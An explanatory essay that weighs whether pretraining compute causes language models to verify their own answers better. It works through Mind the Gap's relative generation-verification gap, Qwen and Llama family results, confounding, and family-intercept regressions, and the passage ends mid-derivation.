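# Does pretraining compute itself make language models better at checking their own answers?

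## The claim that more pretraining compute improves self-verification

In self-verification, a language model judges answers that it produced itself. Developers use it to choose among several attempts at the same question and to decide which of a model's outputs are good enough to train on. Published models that used more computation in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, often do it better. The extra computation may not be the reason, because large models usually also differ from small ones in their data, in what their developers did after pretraining, and in the answers they have to judge.

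*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In one of them, Mrs. Lim gets 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. The task is to work out how much money she made. She got 50 gallons this morning, which brings the total to 200, so she sold 176 gallons for $616.

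Suppose a model usually answers this correctly with $616, but sometimes fails to account for the 24 unsold gallons and answers $700. The model then gets the problem again with one of its answers and must judge whether that answer is correct. If it accepts $616 and rejects $700, someone who doesn't know the solution can use its verdicts to discard wrong answers. If it accepts both, its verdicts don't help. The model that produces an answer is the solver, and the model that judges it is the verifier. In self-verification, the same model does both.

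For some tasks, such as sudoku, checking an answer clearly takes less work than finding one. The milk problem is less clear-cut, since the surest way to check $616 is to redo the sums. Cobbe and colleagues nonetheless expected verification to be the simpler task in general. They trained separate verifier models on solutions labelled right or wrong, and using a verifier to choose among 100 attempts raised accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. In most research on self-verification, the model judges answers without this extra training.

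### Base models and pretraining compute

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on building a family of openly available models, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. Everything afterwards is post-training, which consists of instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to requests, and further rounds of training guided by human preferences or automatic checks. Many developers release a version of the model after each stage, and the first is called the base model.

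A base model has been trained to continue text, but not yet to act as an assistant. To make it verify an answer, researchers have to write a prompt whose natural continuation is a verdict. The model can fail at this because it handles the format badly, even when it could tell right answers from wrong ones in some other way.

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For a model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, predicting one token takes roughly 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

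C ≈ 6ND

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches the figure Meta reports.

The estimate is still standard. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to a list of recent open models, counting only the active parameters in models that use just some of their parameters for each token. The estimate doesn't show how compute is divided between model size and training data. On that list, LFM-2.5-1.2B, with 1.17 billion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, comes to about the same compute as SmolLM3-3B, which has more than twice as many parameters (3 billion) but was trained on less than half as many tokens (11 trillion).

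### How to measure what self-judgment adds

The main evidence for the claim comes from *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in December 2024 and was later accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The paper studies self-improvement, a loop in which a model generates answers, verifies them, filters or reweights them based on the verdicts, and then trains on what remains. The loop can help only if the filtered answers are better than the unfiltered ones. *Mind the Gap* bases its measure, the generation-verification gap, on this difference.

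For a question x, let a(x) be the share of the solver's answers that are right, and b(x) the share that are right among the answers the verifier lets through. Then:

gap = average over questions of [ b(x) − a(x) ]

relative gap = average over questions of [ (b(x) − a(x)) / (1 − a(x)) ]

The denominator 1 − a(x) is the room the solver has left on that question. (The paper's general definition lets the verifier's scores give answers more or less weight; keeping some and dropping the rest is the simplest case.)

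Suppose a model answers two questions 128 times each, and a verifier accepts three quarters of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones on both questions. On the hard question, 32 answers are right. The verifier keeps 24 of these and 24 of the 96 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 points out of a possible 75, or a third. On the easy question, 96 answers are right. The verifier keeps 72 of these and 8 of the 32 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, a gain of 15 points out of a possible 25, or 60%. Averaged over the two questions, the gap is 20 points and the relative gap is about 47%.

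The verifier was equally good on both questions, but the easy one has a smaller absolute gap and a larger relative gap. With a fixed verifier of this kind, the absolute gap shrinks towards zero as the solver approaches a perfect score, because few errors are left to remove. The relative gap is meant to correct for this by dividing the absolute gap by the room left for improvement.

When a solver is already highly accurate on a question, the correction can turn a small loss into a large negative contribution to the relative gap. A question can contribute at most +100%, when the filter removes every error, but its negative contribution has no such limit. For example, if a filter lowers a solver's accuracy from 95% to 90%, the solver loses 5 points when it could have gained at most 5, so the question contributes −100%. A few such questions can cancel substantial gains on others.

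### What the study did and found

Song and colleagues measured both quantities in seven families of base models, where a family is a set of models from one developer that differ chiefly in size. The questions came from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of math problems. Each model answered every question 128 times and then verified each answer once. They also ran smaller experiments on instruction-tuned models, on models judging one another's answers, and on the older Pythia and OPT families.

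The study used several formats for the verdict:

- In multiple choice, the model picks between labelling the answer correct and labelling it incorrect, and the probability it gives to "correct" serves as the score.
- In the chain-of-thought format, the model first writes out some reasoning about the answer and then gives it a numerical score.
- In a tournament, the model compares answers two at a time and the winners advance.

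The main result is that the relative gap rises with pretraining compute. The paper conjectures that the rise is linear in the logarithm of compute, so that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. The absolute gap showed no such trend, as one would expect if stronger solvers leave their verifiers fewer mistakes to catch.

The Qwen-1.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is useful for checking how consistent the trend is because it has seven sizes. The table lists each model's relative gap, measured with chain-of-thought scores and a threshold of 8, along with its token count and estimated compute. The last two come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which collected such figures for dozens of open models.

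| Qwen-1.5 model | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.4 trillion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | −0.13% |
| 1.8B | 2.4 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 3.10% |
| 4B | 2.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²² | 6.92% |
| 7B | 4.0 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.50% |
| 14B | 4.0 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ | 8.00% |
| 32B | 4.0 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 8.40% |
| 72B | 3.0 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 14.96% |

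The relative gap clearly grows with compute, from zero to 15% over a 180-fold increase. A straight line fitted to the seven points against log compute rises about 5.3 percentage points per tenfold increase and explains about 83% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a model family, log compute explains more than 90% of the variation in general benchmark ability.

The score rises unevenly, though. From 4B to 32B, compute grows 13-fold but the score rises only 1.5 points, with a dip along the way that may be noise. From 32B to 72B, compute less than doubles but the score jumps 6.6 points, over two fifths of the whole rise. The seven data points are compatible with either a straight line or a long plateau followed by one exceptional model, and these lead to very different expectations for a model ten times bigger.

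The multiple-choice results fit the trend much less well. Under a filter that *Mind the Gap* labels "top 0.8", the same family scores 15.84% at 7B and −15.54% at 14B. The two models trained on the same number of tokens, so compute doubled while the score fell by 31 points, about twice the whole rise in the table. A negative score means that the filter made results worse on average, relative to the room for improvement. The measure has no lower bound, which may exaggerate the fall but cannot by itself explain why the 7B model's verdicts help and the 14B model's hurt. The most likely explanation is that a bare choice between two labels tests a base model's handling of the format as much as its judgment of the answer, and that writing out some reasoning first makes the verdict steadier. If so, the chain-of-thought results deserve more trust, but the trend still depends on how the model is asked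 to verify, and the multiple-choice results alone would probably not suggest one.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, the gaps were close to zero. An intuitive explanation is that a model that has just given the wrong date for a battle has no other way to find the right one, whereas it can redo a sum.

Later work complicates this. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between checking an answer and producing one. A gap is factual when a model can recognise a fact but not recall it, computational when checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and aesthetic when, for example, a model can recognise good prose but not write it. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as a cure for a fictitious disease, that could not already be in any training data. All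 eight models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed with more exposure, as they became able to do both.

This does not contradict the Natural Questions result. Davidson and colleagues mostly had their models judge answers the models had not produced themselves, and rejecting those when they are wrong is a different task from rejecting one's own wrong answers. But their experiment shows a gap that first widens and then narrows as training continues. For facts, at least, there is little reason to expect the gap to keep widening with compute.

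### From the trend to a causal claim

The claim that compute is the cause needs more than the trend. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Across base models, the self-verification score rises with pretraining compute.
2. The score measures how well a model judges its own answers.
3. Nothing else that varies along with compute explains the rise.

Therefore, more pretraining compute improves self-judgment.

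Song and colleagues report that models trained with more compute are better at self-verification, but they call their scaling analysis "primarily observational". They compared models that developers had already trained in different ways. Training a series of models that differed only in compute would have cost far more. People who use these results have a practical reason to go a step further and conclude that compute causes the improvement. If it does, a developer who builds a larger model can expect it to supervise more of its own training. But if the improvement came from something that merely tends to accompany compute, the developer could pay for a larger model without getting the improvement.

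Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, train models to write better fiction by having them compare their own stories, and claim that the gap grows with model size. They compared two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the larger model gained more from choosing its own best story, whatever the number of drafts. The difference is real, and the larger model took twice the compute on the 6ND estimate, but two models from one developer are weak evidence of a trend. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious. In its experiments, a 1B model often spoiled correct solutions when it revised them, while models of 12B and above came closer to the results of training with known answers. The paper likens this to the earlier scaling results, but notes that other groups have got 1.5B and 3B models to improve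 themselves, and suggests that the domain or the model family may matter a good deal.

The first premise therefore holds in a limited form, for the relative gap on mathematics with some verification formats. Results differ on other measures. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that the reliability of self-verification did not rise steadily with parameter count across the models it tested. It improved from a 1.5B to a 7B Qwen model, but an 8B model from another family did not perform as its size would suggest. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that stronger models become less effective at verifying their own work. Both studies include post-trained models, so neither repeats Song and colleagues' comparison, but their results are a reason to name the measure when stating the premise.

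The second premise looks almost like a definition, and it is the easiest of the three to wave through. The worked example above already contains the difficulty. There the verifier accepted three quarters of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones on both questions, and its relative gap was 33% where the solver was right a quarter of the time and 60% where it was right three quarters of the time. In general, if a verifier accepts a share t of the right answers and a smaller share f of the wrong ones, then on a question with solver accuracy a:

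relative gap = a(t − f) / (f + a(t − f))

The relative gap rises with solver accuracy (a) as long as the verifier accepts some wrong answers (f above zero). Larger models solve more problems, so the relative gap could rise with compute even if every model in a family were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Dividing by the remaining room for improvement removes one effect of solver accuracy, but not this one.

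A verifier can also score well without checking the reasoning. One that only rejected answers that trail off without a final number would earn a positive gap, because base models do produce such answers. Cobbe and colleagues saw signs of something similar in their trained verifiers. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifiers often relied on rather coarse cues instead of checking the solutions thoroughly. Whether prompted base models do the same is an open question, but a rising score doesn't prove that the model has followed the argument it is grading.

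The third premise is needed to infer causation from the correlation. A confounder is something that affects both compute and self-verification, so that they move together even if neither affects the other. For instance, a developer with a large budget may spend it on both bigger training runs and better mathematical data. Song and colleagues chose base models because post-training could have confounded the comparison. That choice removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't address differences that arise during pretraining. Even within the Qwen-1.5 family, the models differ in more than size. The three smallest were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens and the next three on 4 trillion. The largest jump in the score is from the 32B model to the 72B model, which was trained on a quarter less text.

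## When compute counts as the cause, and what comparing model families can show

Suppose Alibaba trained Qwen-1.5 7B again with ten times the compute and kept everything else the same. If the new model judged its own answers more accurately, and did so each time the company repeated the experiment, the extra compute would be the cause of the improvement. Researchers who compare existing models are trying to work out what this experiment would find.

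König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the thought experiment a precise form. Their training recipe, ψ, covers everything the developer controls, including the architecture, the data, the learning rate and even the random seeds. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, and y is the outcome of interest. The effect of the treatment is then:

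τ(a, y; ψ) = E[ y(a) | ψ ] − E[ y(∅) | ψ ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over uncontrolled random variation. For self-verification, y could be the relative gap on GSM8K and a could be a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The effect is defined for a particular recipe. Compute might help a lot under Llama-2's recipe and very little under Qwen-2's, and it would then have no single effect.

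König and colleagues also take over from the social sciences a list of four kinds of validity, and each bears on a different part of the argument for compute:

- Statistical validity concerns whether the sample is large enough for a reliable estimate. On GSM8K, *Mind the Gap* has 21 models in six families.
- Internal validity concerns whether an association reflects a causal effect. This is the premise that nothing else explains the rise.
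- External validity concerns whether an effect found for some recipes holds for the one that matters, such as next year's model.
- Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome are the ones the question is about. If the relative gap rises only because the solver gets more answers right, it fails here as a measure of judgment.

Comparisons of published models are weakest on internal validity. They rest on the assumption that high-compute models don't differ from low-compute ones in other ways that matter, and König and colleagues point out that no one can test this from the data alone. Construct validity is a separate problem that even a perfect experiment wouldn't solve. If the relative gap is the wrong measure, training more models would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

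### Compute can grow in more than one way

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer can increase compute tenfold by using ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or about 3.2 times as many of each. These are different treatments, and there is no particular reason to expect them to have the same effect on self-verification. The extra tokens can also be new text, repeated text or lower-quality text.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that Alibaba built a dataset of 7 trillion tokens for its Qwen-2 models. It then relaxed the quality filter, which let in worse text and expanded the dataset to 12 trillion tokens. Training a model of a given size on the larger set takes about 70% more compute, but the model trained on it showed no significant improvement. The same compute might well have helped if used to train a bigger model, so "more compute" doesn't fully describe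 what the developer did.

In many model families, comparing the models can't show whether compute or size makes them better at checking their own answers. Meta trained all three Llama-2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so their compute is proportional to their parameter count, and no statistical method can separate the effects of the two. A developer who wants to train a small model for longer needs to know which one matters.

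Qwen-1.5 looks more promising for separating compute from model size, since its token counts vary a little. By the counts that Ruan and colleagues collected, log compute explains 83% of the variation in the family's relative gap, but the log of the parameter count alone explains 89%. A fit that includes both parameters and tokens gives tokens a negative coefficient, which would suggest that more training text made the models worse at checking their answers, but seven models are too few to support that conclusion. The token counts are also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues give a single figure of 3 trillion for Qwen-1.5. If that figure holds for every size, compute and size can't be separated in this family either, and the slope rises from 5.3 to 6.0 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

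Properly separating the effects of parameter count and token count requires models from many families. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), a method for predicting benchmark scores, includes the log of the parameter count, the log of the token count and the product of the two as separate terms. The product term allows the benefit of extra text to depend on model size. However, data, architecture and much else also vary across families, along with the token count.

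Missing information makes this harder. Ruan and colleagues have no token count for Mistral 7B, a widely used open model. König and colleagues note that companies routinely keep even the parameter counts of their proprietary models secret, and that the makers of open models often don't describe their data mix. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, wanted large proprietary models in their sample and had to rely on an outside website's estimates for 16 of them. (Their main results held up without those models.)

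The 6ND formula also omits compute used to make the training data. Microsoft's Phi models are unusually capable for their compute in Ruan and colleagues' data, probably because other models generated much of Phi's training text. Phi's total doesn't include the compute used to run those other models.

### Confounders, mediators and effect modifiers

Calendar time is a confounder because it is a proxy for budgets and know-how, which grew together. A developer training a model in 2024 typically had more chips and better data than in 2022. Pooling models from different years in one chart therefore attributes some of the effect of better data to compute, which makes compute look more effective than it is.

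König and colleagues give another example of the same confounder. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Their architecture could explain this, but so could their training data, which changed over the same years. There is a range of evidence that developers increasingly tuned that data towards benchmark tasks.

Mertens and colleagues use the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to estimate how much can change in this way. A model released between late 2022 and autumn 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the scores of models released between mid-2024 and early 2025. The factor was 11 on the hardest questions in MATH. These scores measure problem solving, and self-verification may have changed by more or less. Still, a factor of 7.5 is large enough to distort a trend that spans a 100- to 1,000-fold range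 of compute.

Comparing models from the same period solves this problem only if each period includes models trained with little compute and models trained with a lot. The compute used to train the best-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold over the years that Mertens and colleagues studied, so no early models used as much compute as the largest recent ones.

A related bias comes from what developers choose to publish. König and colleagues point out that some developers test many variants of a model privately and release only the one with the best score. If developers with more compute can also test more variants, their published models will look better partly because of selection. Developers probably don't select for self-verification directly, but they do select for mathematics scores, which may correlate with it.

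Better problem solving, by contrast, is a mediator, a step between compute and self-verification. More compute makes a model better at word problems, and a model that can redo the sums is better able to notice that $700 is wrong. This is one of the ways compute would improve self-verification, so it doesn't compete with the claim that compute does so.

Whether to adjust for solving ability therefore depends on the question. A developer who wants to know if a larger model will filter its own output better should not adjust for it, because the developer benefits whether or not the improvement comes from better solving. Someone who wants to know if compute improves judgment beyond what better solving brings has to hold solving ability fixed, but comparing models with equal accuracy is a risky way to do that. If a low-compute model solves as many problems as a high-compute one, something else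 must have made up the difference, perhaps better mathematical data. If that data also improved the low-compute model's verification, the comparison will understate the effect of compute.

An effect modifier changes how large an effect is, and both the task and the training recipe modify the effect of compute on self-verification. In *Mind the Gap*, the relative gap rises with compute on arithmetic but stays near zero on factual questions. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 7B gained nothing from filtering its own answers, while Qwen-2 72B gained 17 percentage points, from a base accuracy of only 9%. Llama-3 70B was trained with about twice the compute of Qwen-2 72B, but its accuracy fell slightly when it filtered its answers. Someone who tested only the Qwen-2 models would conclude that enough compute brings self-verification on sudoku, but the Llama-3 models show no sign of it.

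The effect of extra text may also depend on model size. Between Llama-2 and Llama-3, Meta raised the token count from 2 trillion to 15 trillion. The relative gap of the smallest model (7B in Llama-2, 8B in Llama-3) rose from 0.39% to 6.16%. For the 70B models it rose only from 12.22% to 13.24%, although compute grew by a similar factor, 8.6 for the small models and 7.5 for the large ones. Perhaps small models have more to gain from extra text, or perhaps the 70B models were already close to the largest gap this format can show. Meta changed more than the token count between the two generations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

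### When a larger model also gets a different recipe

Suppose a developer trains a small model and a large one, then gives the large one an extra month of reinforcement learning because it is the flagship product. If the large model is better at checking its answers, should any improvement from the extra month count as an effect of pretraining compute?

Whether the extra month of post-training counts as an effect of compute depends on why the developer added it. If the company planned a flagship from the start and budgeted for both the larger pretraining run and the extra month, the plan is a confounder. If the company added the month only after the larger run had produced a promising model, then compute led to the extra post-training, and the post-training is a mediator. The published scores would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't determine from them which one occurred.

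König and colleagues' definition helps because it requires a stated treatment. If the treatment is to change pretraining compute and leave the rest of the recipe alone, the extra month isn't part of it, whatever the motive for adding the month. This seems right when the question is what pretraining compute does by itself, since a developer who paid only for the compute wouldn't get the month. It makes more sense to include the month when forecasting how well the next flagship model will check its own work, because that model will probably get an extra month too.

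Some settings have to change with model size even when the rest of the recipe is left alone. The best learning rate usually falls as models grow, and a rate that suits a 1B model could spoil the training of a 70B model. König and colleagues use the term scaling recipe for the rule by which a developer adjusts such settings with size, and this rule should stay fixed. But other things can still grow with pretraining under a fixed rule, as post-training does if a developer always spends a tenth of its budget on it. A workable compromise is to allow the adjustments a larger model needs to train properly, and to exclude extra ingredients that the small model could also have had, such as additional reinforcement learning.

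*Mind the Gap* avoids most of this by using base models, but the same thing can happen during pretraining. Alibaba trained Qwen-2 0.5B on 12 trillion loosely filtered tokens and the larger models on 7 trillion more strictly filtered tokens, partly because of training cost, so data quality depended partly on model size. A line fitted to the chain-of-thought scores of all four Qwen-2 models rises 5.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, but only 2.4 points without the 0.5B model. More than half of the apparent effect in this family therefore depends on a model trained on different data.

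Alibaba also mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen-2, as it had for earlier Qwen models. So a Qwen base model has already had some of the training that other developers may leave until later, which matters when comparing it with their base models.

### Models with nearly the same compute

If compute were the main factor, models with the same compute should have similar relative gaps. The table shows three models within about 17% of one another in compute, and a fourth with much less. The accuracies and gaps are *Mind the Gap*'s results on GSM8K. The token counts come from Ruan and colleagues, except those for Qwen-2, which come from Yang and colleagues.

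| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Solver accuracy | Relative gap, chain-of-thought score | Relative gap, multiple choice (top 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 48.4% | 12.22% | 9.52% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 32 billion | 4 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 70.3% | 8.40% | −6.67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 45.7% | 6.16% | 9.60% |
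| Qwen-2 7B | 7 billion | 7 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 76.4% | 13.73% | 19.74% |

On the chain-of-thought score, Llama-2 70B has twice the relative gap of Llama-3 8B with only slightly more compute. This 6-point difference is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute within the Qwen-1.5 family. It also seems too large to be measurement noise, because similar models get similar scores. Llama-3.1 8B, a later Meta release, scored 7.02%, less than a point from Llama-3 8B, and the 70B models from those two releases also differ by less than a point.

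Solver accuracy doesn't explain the difference between Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 8B, because the two models solve nearly the same share of the problems. Size might explain it. Llama-2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters, and perhaps parameters improve self-verification more than training tokens do. The three models with similar compute fit this idea, since their relative gaps rank in the same order as their sizes.

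Qwen-2 7B has fewer parameters than Llama-3 8B and was trained on less than half as many tokens, yet its relative gap is more than twice as large. If more parameters and more tokens always helped, Qwen-2 7B would have the smaller gap, however the two are weighted. Something other than parameter and token counts must be responsible. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-2's training data contains more and better code and mathematics than its predecessor's, and they suspect that this improves reasoning.

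Part of Qwen-2 7B's lead may also come from its higher solver accuracy, since the relative gap rises with solver accuracy. As a rough estimate, if all questions were equally hard and Llama-3 8B kept accepting right and wrong answers at its current rates, raising its solver accuracy from 46% to Qwen-2 7B's 76% would raise its relative gap from 6.2% to about 9.9%. That is about half of the way to Qwen-2 7B's 13.7%, without any improvement in Llama-3 8B's judgment.

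The comparison between the two Llama models also depends on the format. With the multiple-choice filter in the table, they score about the same, at 9.52% and 9.60%. That filter sets a separate cutoff for each question, so it uses only how a model ranks its answers to that question. With a fixed cutoff of 0.7 for all questions, Llama-2 70B scores 9.25% and Llama-3 8B scores −0.90%. In this format, Llama-3 8B seems to rank its answers to each question about as well as the larger model, but the scores it gives them aren't comparable across questions. That can't fully explain the difference between the models, because Llama-2 70B also leads in the tournament format, by 18.57% to 12.55%, and a tournament needs no cutoff.

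None of this refutes the claim that compute helps. A causal effect can be real and still be smaller than the differences between recipes, just as exercise can lower blood pressure even though some runners have higher blood pressure than some non-runners. But the comparison does show that we can't infer how well a model checks its own answers from its compute alone.

### Pooling families, and giving each its own intercept

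When recipes differ this much, a single line fitted to models from several families can be badly misleading. Each constructed example below has two families of two models. The entries are relative gaps in percent, and the slopes are in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

| What pooling does | Family A, 10²² FLOPs | Family A, 10²³ FLOPs | Family B, 10²³ FLOPs | Family B, 10²⁴ FLOPs | Slope within each family | Slope of one line through all four |
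|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a trend | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +3 |
| Hides a trend | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 | +4 | 0 |
| Reverses a trend | 10 | 14 | 2 | 6 | +4 | −2 |

In the top row, compute has no effect within either family. The pooled line rises because Family B has both a better recipe and more compute, as expected of a newer family. In the other two rows, compute helps within both families, but the family with more compute has a worse recipe, which cancels or outweighs the benefit. Statisticians call this kind of conflict between group and pooled trends Simpson's paradox.

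Calendar time is a reason to worry about the bias in the top row, but the bias could also run the other way. Some developers specialise in making small models perform well, which would flatten a line fitted to all developers' models together. Mertens and colleagues found weak signs of this. Developers of smaller models used compute more efficiently on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

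The standard repair is to give each family its own intercept:

yᵢ = α_f + β log₁₀ Cᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the relative gap of model i, Cᵢ is its compute, α_f is a constant for its family f, and εᵢ is the residual. The slope β then depends only on differences between models of the same family. In each row of the table above, this equation would recover the within-family slope.

*Mind the Gap* gives chain-of-thought scores for 16 models in the Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Ruan et al. and Yang et al. list the models' token counts. A single line fitted to all 16 models rises 5.1 points per tenfold increase in compute. With a separate intercept for each family, the slope is 6.0 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.7 to 8.3. Differences between these families therefore didn't create the trend and, if anything, made it look slightly weaker.

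This supports the claim that compute matters, because the family intercept removes the effect of anything that all the models in a family share, such as the tokenizer, the general architecture, the developer's skill and, if the models came out together, the date. Maia Polo and colleagues, who use family intercepts in the same way, interpret them as each family's efficiency at turning compute into ability. They give the base and instruction-tuned versions of a family separate intercepts, since post-training can shift the whole family up or down.

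A difference between two families' intercepts can also be converted into a multiple of compute. If one family lies δ points above another at equal compute, its advantage equals the gain the fit predicts from multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β), where β is the gain in points per tenfold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues use this conversion for differences between developers. In the fit to 16 models, Qwen-2 lies about 6.2 points above Llama-3, which is equivalent to about 11 times the compute.

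A family intercept doesn't remove the effects of anything that varies with model size within a family, such as token count in Qwen-1.5 or data quality in Qwen-2. The same applies if a developer trains its small models partly on the outputs of its large ones, or if large models have memorized more test questions. The intercept also doesn't control for solver accuracy, which rises with size in all four families.

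Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that differences of this kind can be large. Their equation has an intercept for each major developer and each release period, but it still leaves 47% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores unexplained. Among the major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of this unexplained variation uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On hard mathematics the factor is 186, and nearly all the evidence on self-verification and compute comes from mathematics. Variation within a single family should be smaller, though, because a developer's intercept can cover more than one family, as Meta's covers both Llama-2 and Llama-3.

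The equation also assumes that compute has the same effect in every family. Separate fits give slopes of 5.3 points for Qwen-1.5, 5.4 for Qwen-2, 7.5 for Llama-3 and 12.3 for Llama-2. *Mind the Gap* warns against expecting equal slopes. The common slope of 6.0 is an average weighted towards the families with the most models and the widest range of compute, and it may not be right for any particular recipe.

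### What a line through two or three models can establish

Fitting a separate slope for each family would be closer to König and colleagues' definition, in which the effect is specific to a recipe, but most families have too few models. Of the six families with GSM8K results in *Mind the Gap*, only Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 have more than three. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 have two each, and a line through two points always fits perfectly.

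Adding a third model to a family helps little, as Llama-2 shows. A straight line explains 98% of the variation in its three models' scores, but fitting a slope and an intercept to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. The usual 95% interval for the slope therefore runs from about −12 to +37 points per tenfold increase in compute. Three points of pure noise would fit a line this closely about one time in ten.

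The six families are more convincing together than separately. In all six, the largest model has a higher chain-of-thought relative gap than the smallest. If size made no difference and each family were an independent coin toss, this would happen one time in 64. But the families may not be independent, since three come from Meta and two from Alibaba. The calculation also accounts only for chance. If developers generally treat their large models differently from their small ones, all six families will share the same bias, and adding more families won't remove it.

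### The case for observational scaling laws

Published models are still worth studying despite these problems, because they come from training runs that no university could pay for, at the scale people care about. The alternative is a controlled experiment on small models, but its results may not hold for large ones. *Mind the Gap* found that, in nearly every format, its smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. An experiment confined to models of that size might have found no self-verification to measure.

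Ruan and colleagues make the strongest case for using published models. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for the main ways the scores vary together. A single dimension, which they interpret as general capability, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and three dimensions account for about 97%. They then used a model's position on these dimensions to predict its performance on other, harder tasks.

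The predictions worked well. In the basic test, the researchers fitted their equations to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. In another, they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks. They published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405B version of Llama-3.1. This is a demanding test because nobody can adjust an equation to fit models that don't exist yet. The trend in *Mind the Gap*, by contrast, was fitted to models that had already been measured.

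Ruan and colleagues' predictions had much larger errors when they used training compute instead of benchmark scores, probably because the same amount of compute produces very different capabilities in different model families. Maia Polo and colleagues account for this by using one small model to estimate its family's efficiency, then using that estimate to predict how the family's larger models will perform.

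We can make good predictions like these without knowing the cause. Ruan and colleagues found that scores on a programming test strongly predict how well a model performs as an agent. The score predicts this performance without causing it, either because the training that makes a model good at programming problems also tends to make it a good agent, or because developers who provide one kind of training usually provide the other.

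Whether the relationship between programming scores and agent performance is causal matters once someone acts on it. A developer could raise a model's programming score by training it on the test questions without making the agent any better. The forecast would then fail, because it depends on developers continuing to train models in roughly the usual way. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for leaked test questions or for differences between models within a family, and that it doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining.

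The same goes for self-verification. Someone choosing between two released models from the same family can reasonably bet that the larger one will filter its own answers better, without knowing why. But a developer deciding whether to pay for ten times the compute needs to know whether the compute itself causes the improvement.

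## Stronger models judge different answers

In self-verification, the same model writes the answers and judges them, so a developer who changed only the pretraining compute would change both the judge and the answers it judges. Qwen-1.5 0.5B solves 11% of GSM8K and Qwen-1.5 72B solves 75%, so the smaller model judges mostly wrong answers and the larger one mostly right answers. The kinds of mistakes probably differ too. A weak model may contradict itself halfway through a calculation, while a strong one is more likely to overlook a case and then reason correctly from there.

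Differences in the answers also affect the relative gap, which is assumed to measure how well a model judges its own answers. A larger share of right answers pushes the gap up even if the judging hasn't improved, and subtler errors push it down even if the judging has.

### What a verifier of constant skill would score

The formula given earlier, a(t − f) / (f + a(t − f)), gives the value that the measure in *Mind the Gap* would take for a solver with accuracy a if the verifier never improved. The paper doesn't include this calculation. The formula assumes that the verifier's true positive rate t (the share of right answers it accepts) and false positive rate f (the share of wrong answers it accepts) are the same for every question and every solver, and that the solver answers often enough for chance to average out.

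Accepted right answers make up a × t of everything the solver produced, and all accepted answers together make up f + a(t − f). Dividing the first by the second gives the accuracy after filtering, and subtracting the original accuracy gives the absolute gap:

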